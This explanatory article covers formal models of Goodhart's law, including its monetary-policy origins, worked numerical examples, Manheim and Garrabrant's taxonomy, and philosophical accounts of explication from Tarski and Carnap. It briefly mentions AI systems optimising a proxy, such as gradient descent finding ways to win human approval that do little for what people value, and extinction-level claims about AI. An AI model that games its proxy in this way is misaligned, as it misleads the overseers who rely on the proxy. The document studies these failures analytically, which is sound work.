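# Formal models of Goodhart's law and how to judge whether a formal model captures an informal concept

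## Goodhart's law and the parts of a formal model

Goodhart's law is the claim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. It is named after Charles Goodhart, a British economist who worked on monetary policy at the Bank of England from 1968 to 1985. People now also cite it in education, management, science policy and artificial intelligence, mostly as practical wisdom. A smaller group of economists, mathematicians and AI researchers have tried to model it formally by defining "measure", "target" and "good" and working out the conditions under which the claim is true. They disagree about those conditions, and sometimes about what the claim is.

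### Origin and wordings

At the end of the 1960s the Bank of England wanted to know whether it could predict how much money people and firms would hold, given their incomes and interest rates. Economists call this relationship the demand for money. If it is stable, a central bank can use the quantity of money as a guide to spending and inflation. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, recalls that the Bank asked him to check this for Britain, and that the results, published in 1970, suggested quite a stable relationship both for a narrow definition of money, M1, and for a broad one, £M3, which included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main measure, and used the finding as one argument for scrapping direct limits on bank lending in 1971.

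Within a couple of years the equation for £M3 had broken down, while M1 went on behaving as before. Critics blamed lax monetary policy, but Goodhart attributes much of the breakdown to the change of regime. Once the limits had gone, banks competed for deposits by paying interest so much higher that some borrowers could arguably profit by taking out a loan and depositing the money in a bank. Such loans increased £M3 without financing any spending.

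Goodhart saw the same thing abroad. Demand-for-money equations failed in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and the worst failure was almost always in the equation for the definition of money that the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator. He made the observation in a "jocular footnote" to a paper for a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in 1975, later reprinted as *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984). His own versions of the footnote differ. In *Whither Now?* a regularity "will collapse" whenever a government tries to rely on it for control, while in *Goodhart's law* (2018), an encyclopedia entry in the first person, it "will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it. The difference matters for a proof, because a single regularity that survives would refute the first version but not the second. The remark rested, he writes, on "some limited empirical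 observation", without the theory behind the Lucas critique, a contemporary argument that people change their behaviour when policy changes.

The best-known wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper about the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She built on a chapter about accountability by Keith Hoskin, published the year before. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry for researchers, notes that her example was examination performance. The more everyone expects a good result, the less the results distinguish one student from another. Goodhart's footnote was about a statistical relationship between economic quantities. Hoskin and Strathern made the law about measures, and the word "good" added a judgement that was not in the footnote.

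The American psychologist Donald Campbell had the idea earlier. In *Reforms As Experiments*, Campbell (1969) warned that relying on social indicators tends to make the indicators themselves "the goal of social action", in place of the problems they imperfectly indicate. One of his examples was the Chicago police. When Orlando Wilson reorganised the force, recorded petty larcenies rose sharply, as Wilson had predicted, because he was also reforming how crimes were recorded. Campbell thought that if Wilson had left the record-keeping alone, resentful patrolmen would have created an apparent crime wave by starting to record complaints they had been leaving out. By the mid-1970s Campbell had formulated what is now known as Campbell's law, which states that the more a quantitative social indicator is used in decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort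 the process it is meant to monitor. Goodhart's footnote does not include the second part, about distorting the process.

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say that Campbell arguably has precedence over Goodhart. They suspect that wide use has made the meaning of "Goodhart's law" unclear, and they distinguish four mechanisms behind the law.

### What a formal version must specify

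Suppose a dean wants her department to do valuable research. She cannot observe value directly, but she can count papers. As long as nothing depends on the count, it is a fair guide, because researchers who find out more have more to publish. Then she announces that budgets will depend on the count. Researchers split one study into three papers and drop slow projects. The count rises, and a high count is now weaker evidence of good research than before. Strathern's sentence describes only this weakening of the measure. It does not imply that the research gets worse, though it may.

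A formal model of this story needs six parts. As an example with invented numbers, suppose the department could adopt any of six plans for the coming year.

| Plan | Papers per researcher (M) | Value of the research (G) |
|---|---|---|
| A: hardly any research | 1 | 1 |
| B: a few modest studies | 2 | 3 |
| C: steady work (present practice) | 3 | 5 |
| D: steady work, promptly written up | 4 | 6 |
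| E: results split over several papers | 5 | 5 |
| F: results split and rushed into print | 6 | 4 |

The plans are the *set of options*. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024), a mathematical treatment that starts from Strathern's sentence, the options can be research papers, strategic plans or the weights of a neural network (the adjustable numbers that determine what the network does). The choice of set affects whether relying on the measure does harm. Without plans E and F, the dean could safely choose by paper count alone, because plan D would have both the highest count and the highest value.

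The *goal*, G, is what the dean actually wants, written as a number for each option. The model-builder has to assume that this number exists, but nobody needs to be able to compute it. El-Mhamdi and Hoang allow for a goal that is unknown or too long to describe, and give "being a good scientist" as an example of a goal that is extremely hard to quantify.

The *proxy*, M, is the measure that the dean optimises in place of G, here the paper count. The *error* is M minus G, which is minus 2 for plan C and plus 2 for plan F. This subtraction makes sense only if papers and points of value are measured on the same scale, an assumption that the notation makes easy to miss.

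The next part is the *way of optimising*. The dean might adopt the plan with the highest count, pick at random among the three highest, or move the department up the table from C one plan at a time. *Optimisation pressure* is the strength of this selection or search. In the example, the amount of pressure decides the outcome, since one step from C raises the value from 5 to 6 but three steps bring it down to 4. El-Mhamdi and Hoang rank the options by M, keep only a top share, such as the best 1%, and study what happens as that share shrinks towards zero.

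A model also needs a *baseline*, the situation with which the result is compared. Suppose the dean ends up with plan F, worth 4. She has done harm compared with present practice, which is worth 5, but not compared with picking a plan by rolling a die, because the six values average 4.

Last, the modeller must define when M *ceases to be a good measure*. El-Mhamdi and Hoang treat the measure as no longer good if the correlation between proxy and goal is zero or negative among the options that survive the selection. Another author might ask whether the goal ends up below the baseline, or below the 6 that plan D would have delivered. These criteria can give opposite answers on the same facts. Among D, E and F, value falls with each extra paper, so the count fails the correlation test. Yet the three plans average 5, which is better than a random plan.

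The dean's announcement affects which row of the table the department picks, but it doesn't change the numbers in the table. In Goodhart's case, the new regime changed how banks behaved, which changed the relationship between money and income. A model of his case has to let the numbers change with the policy.

### Mathematical vocabulary

A *probability distribution* assigns a probability to each possible value of a quantity, and the probabilities add up to 1. If a roll of a fair die picks one of the six plans, each plan has probability 1/6. For a quantity that can take any value in a range, such as a person's height, the distribution is a curve, and the area under the curve between two heights is the probability that the person's height falls between them.

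The *average*, or expected value, weights each value by its probability. In the example, the average for the goal is E[G] = 4. An *average given a condition* uses only the cases that meet the condition. A vertical bar marks the condition, so E[G | M ≥ 4] = 5 means that the average value of the research is 5 among plans with at least four papers. Much of the formal work on Goodhart's law studies how this average changes as the threshold for M rises.

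*Correlation* measures how closely two quantities keep to a straight line when plotted against each other. It runs from −1 (one falls steadily as the other rises) through 0 to 1. To compute it, take each option's deviation from the average of M and from the average of G, multiply the two, and average the products; this is the covariance. Then divide by the square root of the product of the two variances, a variance being the average squared deviation of a single quantity:

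correlation = Cov(M, G) / √(Var(M) × Var(G))

Over all six plans the covariance is 1.83 and the variances are 2.92 and 2.67, which gives a correlation of about 0.66. Among the top three plans it is −1. A dean who knew only the overall correlation would have learned nothing about the plans her policy would lead to. Correlation can also miss a relationship that isn't linear. If plans with 1, 2 and 3 papers had values of 5, 0 and 5, the correlation would be zero, although the count would determine the value exactly.

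The *tail* of a distribution is the part far from the centre, where the extreme values lie. Tails are usually compared with that of the exponential distribution. In its simplest form, the chance that a quantity exceeds x is e^(−x), so it exceeds 10 about once in 22,000 draws and 20 about once in 485 million. A *light tail*, such as that of human height, shrinks at least that fast. A *heavy tail*, such as that of personal wealth, shrinks much more slowly. If the chance of exceeding x is 1/x² (for x of 1 or more), the quantity exceeds 10 once in a hundred draws and 20 once in four hundred. An exponential quantity that exceeds 10 does so by 1 on average, and one that exceeds 20 also does so by 1 on average. For the 1/x² quantity, the average excess is 10 in the first case and 20 in the second. Tails matter for proxies because an option can score extremely high on M through a high goal value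 or a huge error, and the tails of the goal value and the error determine which is more likely.

Some models concern a series of decisions instead of a single choice. A *policy* is a rule that says what an agent (a person, a firm, a program) does in each situation. The *return* is the total score the agent collects over the series, and the *expected return* is the average of that total over all chance outcomes. Suppose a researcher's result each year is strong or weak with equal probability, and journals accept every strong paper and 40% of the weak ones. Over two years, she can expect 1 publication if she submits only strong results and 1.4 if she submits everything. Suppose the goal, however, gives 1 point for each strong paper published and takes away half a point for each weak one, which wastes readers' time. The expected return is then 1 for the selective policy and 0.8 for submitting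 everything, so the selective policy is better by the goal but worse by publication count.

### Why a saying is not enough

Campbell remarked that measures are not all equally susceptible to pressure. In his Chicago figures, recorded homicides barely changed while recorded larcenies rose sharply, presumably because a killing is harder to leave out of the records than a stolen bicycle. Strathern's sentence, taken literally, applies equally to both statistics. It also contains no quantity, so a dean who has read it cannot tell whether she is about to move from C to D, in which case she should continue, or from D to F.

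Goodhart's law doesn't cover prevention, so practitioners have had to improvise. Campbell (1991), in *Methods For The Experimenting Society*, first presented in 1971, traces voter registration lists and poll watchers to earlier abuses, which arose because votes affected decisions. He expected opinion surveys to need similar protection once governments acted on them. He also recommended using several imperfect measures at once, which is sensible if each measure errs in a different way, but much less so if one trick inflates them all.

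*Goodhart's law* notes that central banks tended to choose the definition of money with the most stable record up to that date. The best record out of several is partly due to luck, which does not last, so the chosen definition could have fallen furthest short of its record even if no bank or borrower had changed its behavior. The British loans that went straight back into deposits point to a real reaction, but both explanations fit the international pattern. The right remedy depends on the mechanism, because a longer run of data would have helped against luck but would not have stopped a borrower who could make money by redepositing a loan.

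## Stating which informal claim the model should capture

People use the name "Goodhart's law" for at least four different effects of optimising a proxy. A proof about one may imply nothing about the others, so a model-builder has to say which one she means before writing any equations.

### Four outcomes

*Decoupling* means that among options with high proxy values, the proxy no longer carries information about the goal. *Shortfall* means that optimising the proxy leaves the goal below its best attainable value. *Reversal* means that the goal first rises and then falls as pressure on the proxy grows. *Net harm* means that optimising the proxy leaves the goal below its baseline value.

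Small changes to the dean's six plans distinguish these outcomes. Plans A to F still bring 1 to 6 papers per researcher, and the dean still moves the department from plan C to plan F one paper per researcher at a time. Only the value of the research differs from row to row.

| Value (G) of plans A, B, C, D, E, F | From C to F, the goal … | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 3, 5, 6, 6, 6 | rises to 6 and stays there | decoupling only |
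| 1, 9, 5, 6, 7, 8 | rises at every step | shortfall only |
| 1, 3, 5, 8, 7, 6 | rises to 8, then falls to 6 | reversal and shortfall |
| 1, 3, 7, 6, 5, 4 | falls at every step | net harm and shortfall |

In the top row, plans D and F have the same count, but the department loses nothing as a result. In the next row, plan B is a slow project that yields few papers but is worth more than any other plan. The dean sees steady progress and never learns that she missed it. In the bottom row, current practice was already the best plan, so there is no initial rise to reverse.

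The original numbers (1, 3, 5, 6, 5, 4) show shortfall, reversal and net harm but, strictly speaking, no decoupling. Among the top three plans, each extra paper lowers value by exactly one point, so a dean who knew this could still work out a plan's value from its count, taking a lower count to mean a higher value. But the measure has stopped being good by El-Mhamdi and Hoang's correlation test.

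Net harm implies shortfall if the baseline is attainable, and reversal implies it unless the goal later recovers. No other implication holds among the four.

In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Sven Neth (2026) distinguishes shortfall from net harm, calling them "ideal proxy loss" and "actual proxy loss" respectively. Neth imagines a world with an amount x of happiness and an amount y of beauty, whose value is x + y. Resources are limited, so 2^x + 2^y can be at most 20, and neither amount can go below zero. The best attainable state has x and y both at about 3.32, for a value of 6.64. Someone who can measure only happiness, and maximises it, ends with x at about 4.25 and no beauty, for a value of 4.25. The shortfall is about 2.4 wherever she starts. But with the same proxy and the same options, she does harm if she starts with 3 of each, worth 6, and improves things slightly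 if she starts with 2 of each, worth 4. Even when she starts with 2 of each, a reversal is possible. She can raise x to 4 without changing y, which brings the value up to 6, but every further gain in happiness then requires a larger loss of beauty.

Papers label these outcomes differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang call Goodhart's law "weak" when the correlation at the top is near zero and "strong" when it is negative. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, call it "weak" when the goal stays below its maximum and "strong" when the goal falls to its minimum. They add a "benign" version, which is decoupling without shortfall. In their example, the goal and the error both follow normal distributions (bell curves). If the two are independent and equally spread out, each extra point of M adds half a point of G on average, however high M already is. Yet the correlation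 among the surviving options shrinks towards zero, because those options have almost the same M while their goal values remain scattered. It is debatable whether such a measure has "ceased to be good".

Other papers use the name for claims about much worse outcomes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) applies it to the idea that optimising a proxy can lead to undesirable outcomes, and looks for conditions under which the outcome is catastrophic. *Extinction Risks from AI* (Kovarik, van Merwijk and Mattsson, 2024) formulates an "Extinction-level Goodhart's Law", the claim that virtually any goal specification leads to human extinction if something pursues it to the extreme. A theorem about correlations in the top 1% neither supports nor refutes this extinction claim.

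### What Goodhart and Strathern's wordings commit a model to

Goodhart predicted in a footnote that a regularity between two observed quantities will break when someone uses it for control. Decoupling comes closest to this, but it can occur while the relationship stays fixed, as in the dean's table, whereas Goodhart's banks changed the relationship itself. A regularity can also break while the measure stays useful. Suppose spending used to rise by 1% with every 1% rise in the quantity of money, but rises by only 0.3% once the central bank starts to control money. The old equation is now wrong, but money still predicts spending.

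A measure can "cease" to be good, as Strathern puts it, only if it was good before, so a model of her claim has to include a stage at which the proxy works. Her sentence is also ambiguous, because a "good measure" may be good evidence or a good thing to aim at. Her own example is about evidence. Examination results no longer distinguish one student from another, even though all the students may have learned more than their predecessors did.

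Neither Goodhart's wording nor Strathern's implies that the goal gets worse, so a model that derives net harm proves more than either of them said. Many people who cite them mean something stronger than decoupling, however, and a model that derives only decoupling doesn't capture that stronger claim.

### Manheim and Garrabrant's four mechanisms

The standard classification sorts cases by what makes the proxy diverge from the goal. Garrabrant first published it in a blog post, *Goodhart Taxonomy*, and developed it further with Manheim. They describe a regulator who can see the proxy value M of each possible state of a system but not its goal value G, and who permits only states with M above some threshold. They define a Goodhart effect as optimisation causing the statistical relationship between M and G to collapse.

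*Regressional Goodhart* requires only an imperfect proxy. The model is M = G + noise, with normally distributed noise. Selecting for high M selects for both high G and lucky noise. If G and the noise are independent, with mean zero and equal variance, a state with M = 4 has an average G of 2 and average noise of 2. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, give the example of a coach who drafts basketball players by height alone. Height correlates with ability, but if the coach takes height at face value, the team will be worse than he expects. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this mechanism as unavoidable with any inexact measure, but note that the selected states are still better than the unselected ones.

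*Extremal Goodhart* occurs when selection pushes the metric M into a range where its old relationship to the goal G no longer holds. In one version, the modeller has fitted a simple formula to ordinary cases, and terms that were negligible there become large. In another, the system itself behaves differently beyond some point a, so that G = M + x up to a, and G = M + y above it. For example, a wind gauge may read too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, which makes a rule that predicts damage from its readings inaccurate.

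*Causal Goodhart* occurs when a regulator relies on a correlation between proxy and goal, but causation doesn't run in the direction the intervention requires. Carrying an umbrella is correlated with rain, for example, but doesn't cause it. The regulator may act on a common cause of proxy and goal, on a step between them, or on the proxy directly. In the model of direct action, the regulator sets the proxy M to some value and the goal G doesn't change, as when a teacher raises her pupils' grades without teaching them anything.

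*Adversarial Goodhart* involves another agent with goals of its own. The usual illustration is a bounty on dead cobras that British authorities supposedly offered in colonial India, which led people to breed cobras. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's models is more subtle. The regulator's proxy is her goal plus an extra factor X. The agent, who has seen this, selects states by his own goal multiplied by X. Suppose X is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the agent's goal, which is always positive. Over all states, the product is uncorrelated with his goal. But the regulator will later favour states where X is +1, and among those the product equals his goal exactly, so he has steered her selection towards what he wants. (The authors say that the overall correlation is zero for a normally distributed X with any average. In fact the average has to be zero as well.)

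### Mechanisms and outcomes are different questions

The classification makes the states, the goal, the proxy and the selection threshold explicit. It doesn't define a measure of "collapse", set a baseline, or include a theorem about when the goal suffers. Even in its own simple models, whether a collapse occurs depends on the measure. In the regressional case just described, the average goal value stays at half of M at every level of M, while the correlation between M and the goal declines among the selected states.

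In the extremal model, whether optimisation helps can depend on where the search stops. With the break at a = 100, x = 0 and y = −50, the goal drops from 100 to about 50 as M passes 100. It then rises one for one with M, so the proxy is perfectly informative above the break. If the search stops at M = 120, the goal is only 70 and optimisation has backfired, but if it continues to M = 160, the goal reaches 110, above its earlier peak, and optimisation has succeeded. So someone who has correctly diagnosed "extremal Goodhart" still does not know whether to expect decoupling, reversal or net harm.

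The causal cases show the same thing. Manheim and Garrabrant consider a teacher who trains general test-taking skills, and note that this lowers the correlation between two tests but need not make the overall outcome worse than it would be without the training. A teacher who alters grades makes them useless as evidence but doesn't affect learning. If she alters them during time she used to spend preparing lessons, learning suffers too, although the mechanism is the same.

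The mechanism matters most when choosing a remedy. Demski and Garrabrant give a regressional case that statistics can almost completely correct. The goal follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the proxy is the goal plus or minus 10, with even odds. A proxy value of 11 then almost certainly means a goal value of 1, and a proxy value of −8 almost certainly means a goal value of 2. Someone who knows how the error works will therefore choose an option that scores −8 over one that scores 11. This kind of correction doesn't help the person with the umbrella.

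Critics have disputed two of the classification's four categories. Fronsdal, in *A Model of Goodhart's Law*, objects that "adversarial" does not belong beside the other three, since an adversary can exploit any of them, and he moves it to a separate list of processes that bring the mechanisms into play. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* argues that regressional Goodhart isn't Goodhart at all. This objection has some force, because the regressional model guarantees only that the goal value is lower than the proxy suggested. That is none of the four outcomes, since the chosen option may still be the best one available.

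Mateusz's *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* deals with this by making regret part of the definition. A Goodhart failure occurs when a result falls short of expectations and shows that a different intervention would have been better. The typology, whose ideas Mateusz credits to a collaborator called Justin, sorts failures by the false belief behind them, which may be about what causes what, the form of the dependence, or the distribution of chance factors. In one example, researchers developed drugs to remove the amyloid plaques found in Alzheimer's disease, but the plaques may be only a symptom. The definition is useful for diagnosis, but it makes Goodhart's law depend on what the optimiser expected, so a cynical dean who foresaw the split papers would not have suffered a failure, whatever happened to the research.

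### Garrabrant's challenge and Maxwell's answer

In the blog post *Constructing Goodhart*, John Wentworth describes a challenge he attributes to Scott Garrabrant: to find a model in which optimising something almost right does net harm, meaning that it gives worse results than not optimising at all. Wentworth calls this surprisingly hard, given how common Goodhart's law seems to be in practice.

Garrabrant asked a different question in *how does gradient descent interact with goodhart*, namely whether the method of search matters. One can look for an option with a high proxy value by sampling at random until one turns up, or by gradient descent, which improves an option in small steps, each in the direction that raises the proxy value fastest. He proposed comparing options found by the two methods that have the same proxy value, to see which have the higher goal value. He suspected that gradient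 descent would find ways to win human approval that do little for what people really value.

John Maxwell replied that the answer depends almost entirely on the shapes of the goal and the error. If the error has many narrow peaks with broad bases, gradient search will climb them, while random sampling will rarely hit one. He added that, more generally, if the proxy is the goal plus unrelated noise of roughly constant size, people are "still best off maximizing the heck out of that proxy". Wentworth's summary was that without much more substantive assumptions, "there is no Goodhart effect".

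A toy case shows why Maxwell is right about this set-up. The goal is 0 or 1 and the error is −10 or +10, with all four combinations equally common. Although the error is ten times as large as the difference between the goal values, only options with a goal value of 1 and an error of +10 reach the highest proxy value, 11.

Maxwell stressed that constant, unrelated noise is an important assumption, and a small change to the example shows why. If the error is −20 or +20 when the goal is 0, but stays at −10 or +10 when the goal is 1, it still averages zero in both groups, and the overall correlation between proxy and goal is still positive. But the highest proxy value, 20, now comes with a goal value of 0, which is worse than the average of 0.5 from picking at random. Maxwell's own example was a machine-learning model whose errors grow on inputs unlike its training data.

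"No Goodhart effect" is therefore correct only if the effect means net harm or reversal. Decoupling still occurs with normal distributions, which satisfy Maxwell's assumptions. The size of rare errors also matters, as *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* warns against optimising hard when an independent error has a heavy tail. Wentworth's own answer to the challenge was a model in which the proxy leaves out part of what matters.

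One respondent ran the kind of experiment that Garrabrant had proposed. A small neural network served as the goal, and another network, trained on only 50 of its values, served as the proxy. Among options with equal proxy values, those found by gradient search scored worse on the goal than those found by random sampling. When the proxy network was trained to match the goal's slopes instead of its values, gradient search did better. For these networks, then, the answer to Garrabrant's question is that either method can do better. The experiment doesn't meet Wentworth's version of the challenge, because it compares two ways of optimising with each other and not with doing nothing.

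### Clear cases and clear non-cases

A model can get its mathematics right and still describe something that nobody would call Goodhart's law. One check is a list of examples on which competent users of the phrase agree. A model should deliver the stated outcome for the following clear cases:

- Britain's £M3 after 1971, where a stable relationship broke down under the new regime.
- The old story of Soviet nail factories. Planners judged them by the number of nails, and they made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The count rose and the value fell.
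- The cobra bounty, whether or not it happened. In the story there were more cobras at the end than before, which is net harm.
- An overtrained neural network. Fronsdal trained one with 50 neurons on just ten data points. Its error on new data fell for the first ten rounds of training and then rose, while its error on the training data kept falling. This is a reversal.

It should find no reversal or net harm in these clear non-cases:

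- Smallpox cases as the target of a vaccination programme. Dan Davies points out in *trying to do something you probably shouldn't* that the number does not stop being a good measure of smallpox when officials aim to reduce it. One of his readers objected that officials can also reduce *reported* cases by testing less, so the example assumes honest counting.
- The number of nails as a guide to how many machines to buy. In Wentworth's version of the factory, extra machines affect the value of the output only through the number of nails, so the proxy is safe for this decision although it is dangerous for choosing the mould.
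- Very large neural networks that fit their training data perfectly. El-Mhamdi and Hoang note that such networks usually do best on new data as well, even though a perfect training score can no longer tell one of them from another.
- A proxy that was never any good, such as shoe size as a measure of programming skill. Hiring by shoe size is foolish, but nothing has ceased to work. Davies says something similar about schools: much of what people condemn as "teaching to the test" is really "not testing the right thing".

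The overtrained network and the very large ones are especially useful to compare because they have the same proxy. A model that predicts failure whenever someone maximizes a proxy will get one of the two cases wrong.

Two popular examples are too contested for the list. Manheim and Garrabrant count the basketball draft as a Goodhart case, but their critics don't. Inflation targeting looks like a success, and Davies argues that Goodhart cannot have opposed targets in general because he advised on New Zealand's Reserve Bank Act of 1989. But another reader replied that the link between 2% inflation and a good economy may itself be collapsing because it is being used for control.

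## What it means for a formal model to capture an informal concept

A list of clear cases can expose a bad model, but two models may agree on every listed case and still disagree on others. Logicians and philosophers faced this problem long before anyone modelled Goodhart's law, when they tried to define words such as "true" and "probable" exactly. They differed mainly over how far an exact concept may depart from the ordinary one.

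### Tarski's two conditions

In *The Semantic Conception of Truth and the Foundations of Semantics* (1944), the logician Alfred Tarski wanted a definition of truth that would "catch hold of the actual meaning of an old notion". He required the definition to be *formally correct* and *materially adequate*.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tarski's Truth Definitions*, a formally correct definition of truth should have the form "for every x, x is true if and only if …", or be provably equivalent to a sentence of that form, and the word "true" must not occur after "if and only if". Defining a good measure as "a measure that is good to aim at" would break this rule by reusing "good".

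Material adequacy concerns how well a definition fits the existing notion. Tarski started from single sentences, such as "snow is white". People accept that this sentence is true if and only if snow is white, whatever else they believe about truth. Every other sentence has an equivalence of the same form, and a definition of truth is materially adequate if all these equivalences follow from it. Tarski called each equivalence a partial definition because it defines truth for only one sentence.

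Any two definitions that satisfy this condition agree on which sentences are true. By either definition, "snow is white" is true exactly when snow is white, so they agree about that sentence, and the same argument works for every other sentence in the language.

The clear cases of Goodhart's law narrow the choice of model much less. Suppose everyone agrees that the dean's original plans, with values 1, 3, 5, 6, 5 and 4, are a case of it, and that plans with values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 are not. One modeller holds that a measure has failed if its correlation with the goal is zero or negative among the three plans with the most papers. Her colleague holds that it has failed if the dean ends up below present practice. Both tests classify the agreed cases correctly. But if the values are 1, 3, 5, 8, 7 and 6, the correlation among the top three is −1, while the department moves from plan C, worth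 5, to plan F, worth 6, so the measure has failed only by the correlation test. To settle the matter, the modellers would need another condition that both accept, or a counterexample to one of their tests.

Even Tarski could not keep everything in the ordinary notion of truth. By the usual equivalence, the sentence "this sentence is not true" is true if and only if it is not true, which is a contradiction. English contains such sentences, so no consistent definition can satisfy this equivalence for every English sentence. Tarski therefore defined truth only for languages that cannot describe the truth of their own sentences, and he gave the definition in a second, richer language. For everyday speech, he thought only an approximation was possible, using an exactly specified language that differs from the natural one as little as possible.

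He also had practical advice on finding out what people mean. He had heard that in one group only 15% agreed that "true" meant "agreeing with reality" to them, but 90% agreed that "it is snowing" is true if and only if it is snowing. He didn't report how many people took part, so this is weak evidence that people answer more reliably about instances than about general formulas. If one word turns out to cover several notions, he recommended using a different term for each, and he would not have minded calling his own notion "frue" if a congress of truth theorists had voted for that name.

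### Carnap's four requirements

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap described *explication*, which means replacing an inexact concept with an exact one that can serve the same purposes. The new concept should be exact, fruitful, simple and similar to the old one, though it need not match it completely.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* illustrates the method with the definition of "planet". By 2006 astronomers had found several objects orbiting the Sun that resembled the nine known planets, but they had no binding definition to settle which ones counted as planets. The International Astronomical Union then adopted a definition under which a planet orbits the Sun, has enough mass for its own gravity to make it nearly round, and "has cleared the neighbourhood around its orbit". Pluto fails the last condition, so the number of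 planets fell from nine to eight.

Carnap used *similarity* to mean that people should be able to use the new concept in most cases where they have used the old one. A definition of "planet" that keeps eight of the old nine easily meets this standard. He added that "close similarity is not required, and considerable differences are permitted", and his own example involves a larger change. "Fish" once meant roughly any animal that lives in water, including whales, until zoologists replaced it with a concept that covers only cold-blooded vertebrates with gills. Österblom (2025), in *Broadening Explication*, a doctoral thesis on Carnap's method, agrees with the philosopher Georg Brun that the two concepts need not even apply to the same things. For example, mathematicians can identify the natural numbers with sets in several incompatible ways, and each way works. The old and new concepts need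 to be similar in what people can use them for.

*Exactness* requires explicit rules of use. The rule about clearing an orbit looks vague because it contains no number. Österblom, following the philosopher Peter Ludlow, explains that this has caused little trouble because our solar system has a wide gap between bodies that dominate their orbital zone and bodies that move among a swarm of similar ones, so there are no borderline cases. Around a young star, where orbits are still being cleared, the same rule would leave many borderline cases. Whether a definition is exact enough depends on the cases its users will meet. In a later reply to critics, Carnap asked only that the new concept be more precise than the old one. He did not insist on symbols or formal logic.

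A concept is *fruitful* if people can use it to state many general truths, which are laws for an empirical concept and theorems for a logical one. Zoologists can say more about cold-blooded vertebrates with gills, which share many traits, than about animals that live in water, which have little else in common. Justus (2011) points out in *Carnap on concept determination* that biologists now exclude whales from fish because of their ancestry. Fruitfulness also explains why astronomers did not simply define a planet as one of nine named bodies. Such a list would have been exact, simple and perfectly faithful to previous usage, but useless for stating anything general about planets. Carnap did not resolve the difficulty that anyone can multiply general statements by making trivial changes to them, which makes a bare count of theorems a poor measure of a definition's worth.

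*Simplicity* matters least, and Carnap used it mainly to choose between concepts that do equally well on the other requirements. The definition of "planet" would be simpler without the condition about clearing the orbit, and Pluto would qualify, but so would Ceres, Eris and other round bodies that few people had thought of as planets.

Philosophers disagree about which requirement matters most. Carnap once called greater precision the only essential requirement, but he also described psychological quantities that researchers had defined by exact tests and then dropped because no laws connected them with anything else. Justus holds that precision is valuable because it usually makes a concept more fruitful. Österblom thinks this subordinates exactness to fruitfulness too much, at least as a reading of Carnap. The psychological quantities are a useful warning for modellers, because "the correlation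 among the top 1% of options" is also exact, and that alone is no reason to care about it.

### Two exact versions of one idea

Carnap's requirements, unlike Tarski's condition, can fail to single out one best definition. Justus shows this with ecological stability, a concept descended from the old idea of a balance of nature. Mathematical ecologists often use a definition named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. An ecosystem's equilibrium is stable in this sense if, for every distance ε > 0, there is a distance δ > 0 such that a system that starts within δ of the equilibrium stays within ε of it at all later times.

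Field ecologists often prefer a measure that David Tilman proposed in 1999, which compares a community's average total biomass with the size of its fluctuations:

temporal stability = average total biomass / standard deviation of total biomass

Suppose a meadow has two plant species, each with an average biomass of 50 and a variance of 100. If they vary independently, the variance of the total is 200. The meadow's stability is the average total biomass divided by the standard deviation (the square root of the variance), which gives 100/√200, or about 7.1. If one species tends to do well when the other does badly, with a covariance of −50, the variance of the total is only 100 and stability rises to 10, although each species fluctuates as much as before.

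The two definitions can disagree about the same ecosystem. If an ecosystem is at an equilibrium but the slightest disturbance would drive it away, it is unstable by Lyapunov's definition. Yet as long as nothing disturbs it, its biomass doesn't fluctuate, so Tilman's measure of its stability is infinite. The definitions are also useful to different people. Lyapunov's connects stability with a large body of mathematics, but testing it directly would mean watching an ecosystem forever, whereas Tilman's needs only a series of biomass measurements. Ecologists gain little by declaring one of them the true meaning of "stability", as long as they say which one they are using.

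Goodhart's law is in a similar position, and the evaluative word "good" in Strathern's sentence adds a complication. Österblom concludes that an explication may keep, remove or add evaluative meaning, depending on what its users need. El-Mhamdi and Hoang removed it when they replaced "good measure" with a condition on correlation. That makes it possible to prove theorems, but a reader who wants to know whether the dean's policy is a bad idea has to supply the evaluation separately.

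Österblom also revises Carnap's list. Something must have similarity and explicit rules to count as an explication. Five further qualities make it a good one: sharp boundaries, connections with other important concepts, fruitfulness, simplicity (which includes having few separate dimensions) and *intersubjectivity* (different users apply the concept in the same way). Österblom concedes that he cannot prove his list superior, because the criteria are deliberately loose and leave much to judgement. Intersubjectivity is still a helpful addition here, because people can disagree about whether an explicit condition holds. For example, two professors who disagree about the value of each research plan will disagree about whether "the goal ends below the baseline".

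### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the British philosopher Peter Strawson objected that explication does not solve the problems that lead people to ask about a concept. He wrote that offering a scientific replacement to someone puzzled by an everyday notion is like giving a physiology textbook to a person who sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart. To lay down rules for a new concept, he argued, is "to change the subject". Strawson added that the puzzled person usually knows perfectly well how to use the old word but wants to understand how the concept works, which a different concept cannot explain.

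Carnap replied that such people "usually believe they know this very well, but often deceive themselves". His example was Zeno's paradoxes of motion. In one version, a runner must first cover half the track, then half of what remains, and so on for ever, so it seems that he can never finish. The mistake is to assume that infinitely many stretches must take infinitely long. The puzzle arises in ordinary language, but the solution needs the mathematics of infinite series. After n stretches the runner has covered 1 − 1/2ⁿ of the track, and the sum 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … equals exactly 1. At a steady speed the times shrink in the same proportion, so their sum is also finite.

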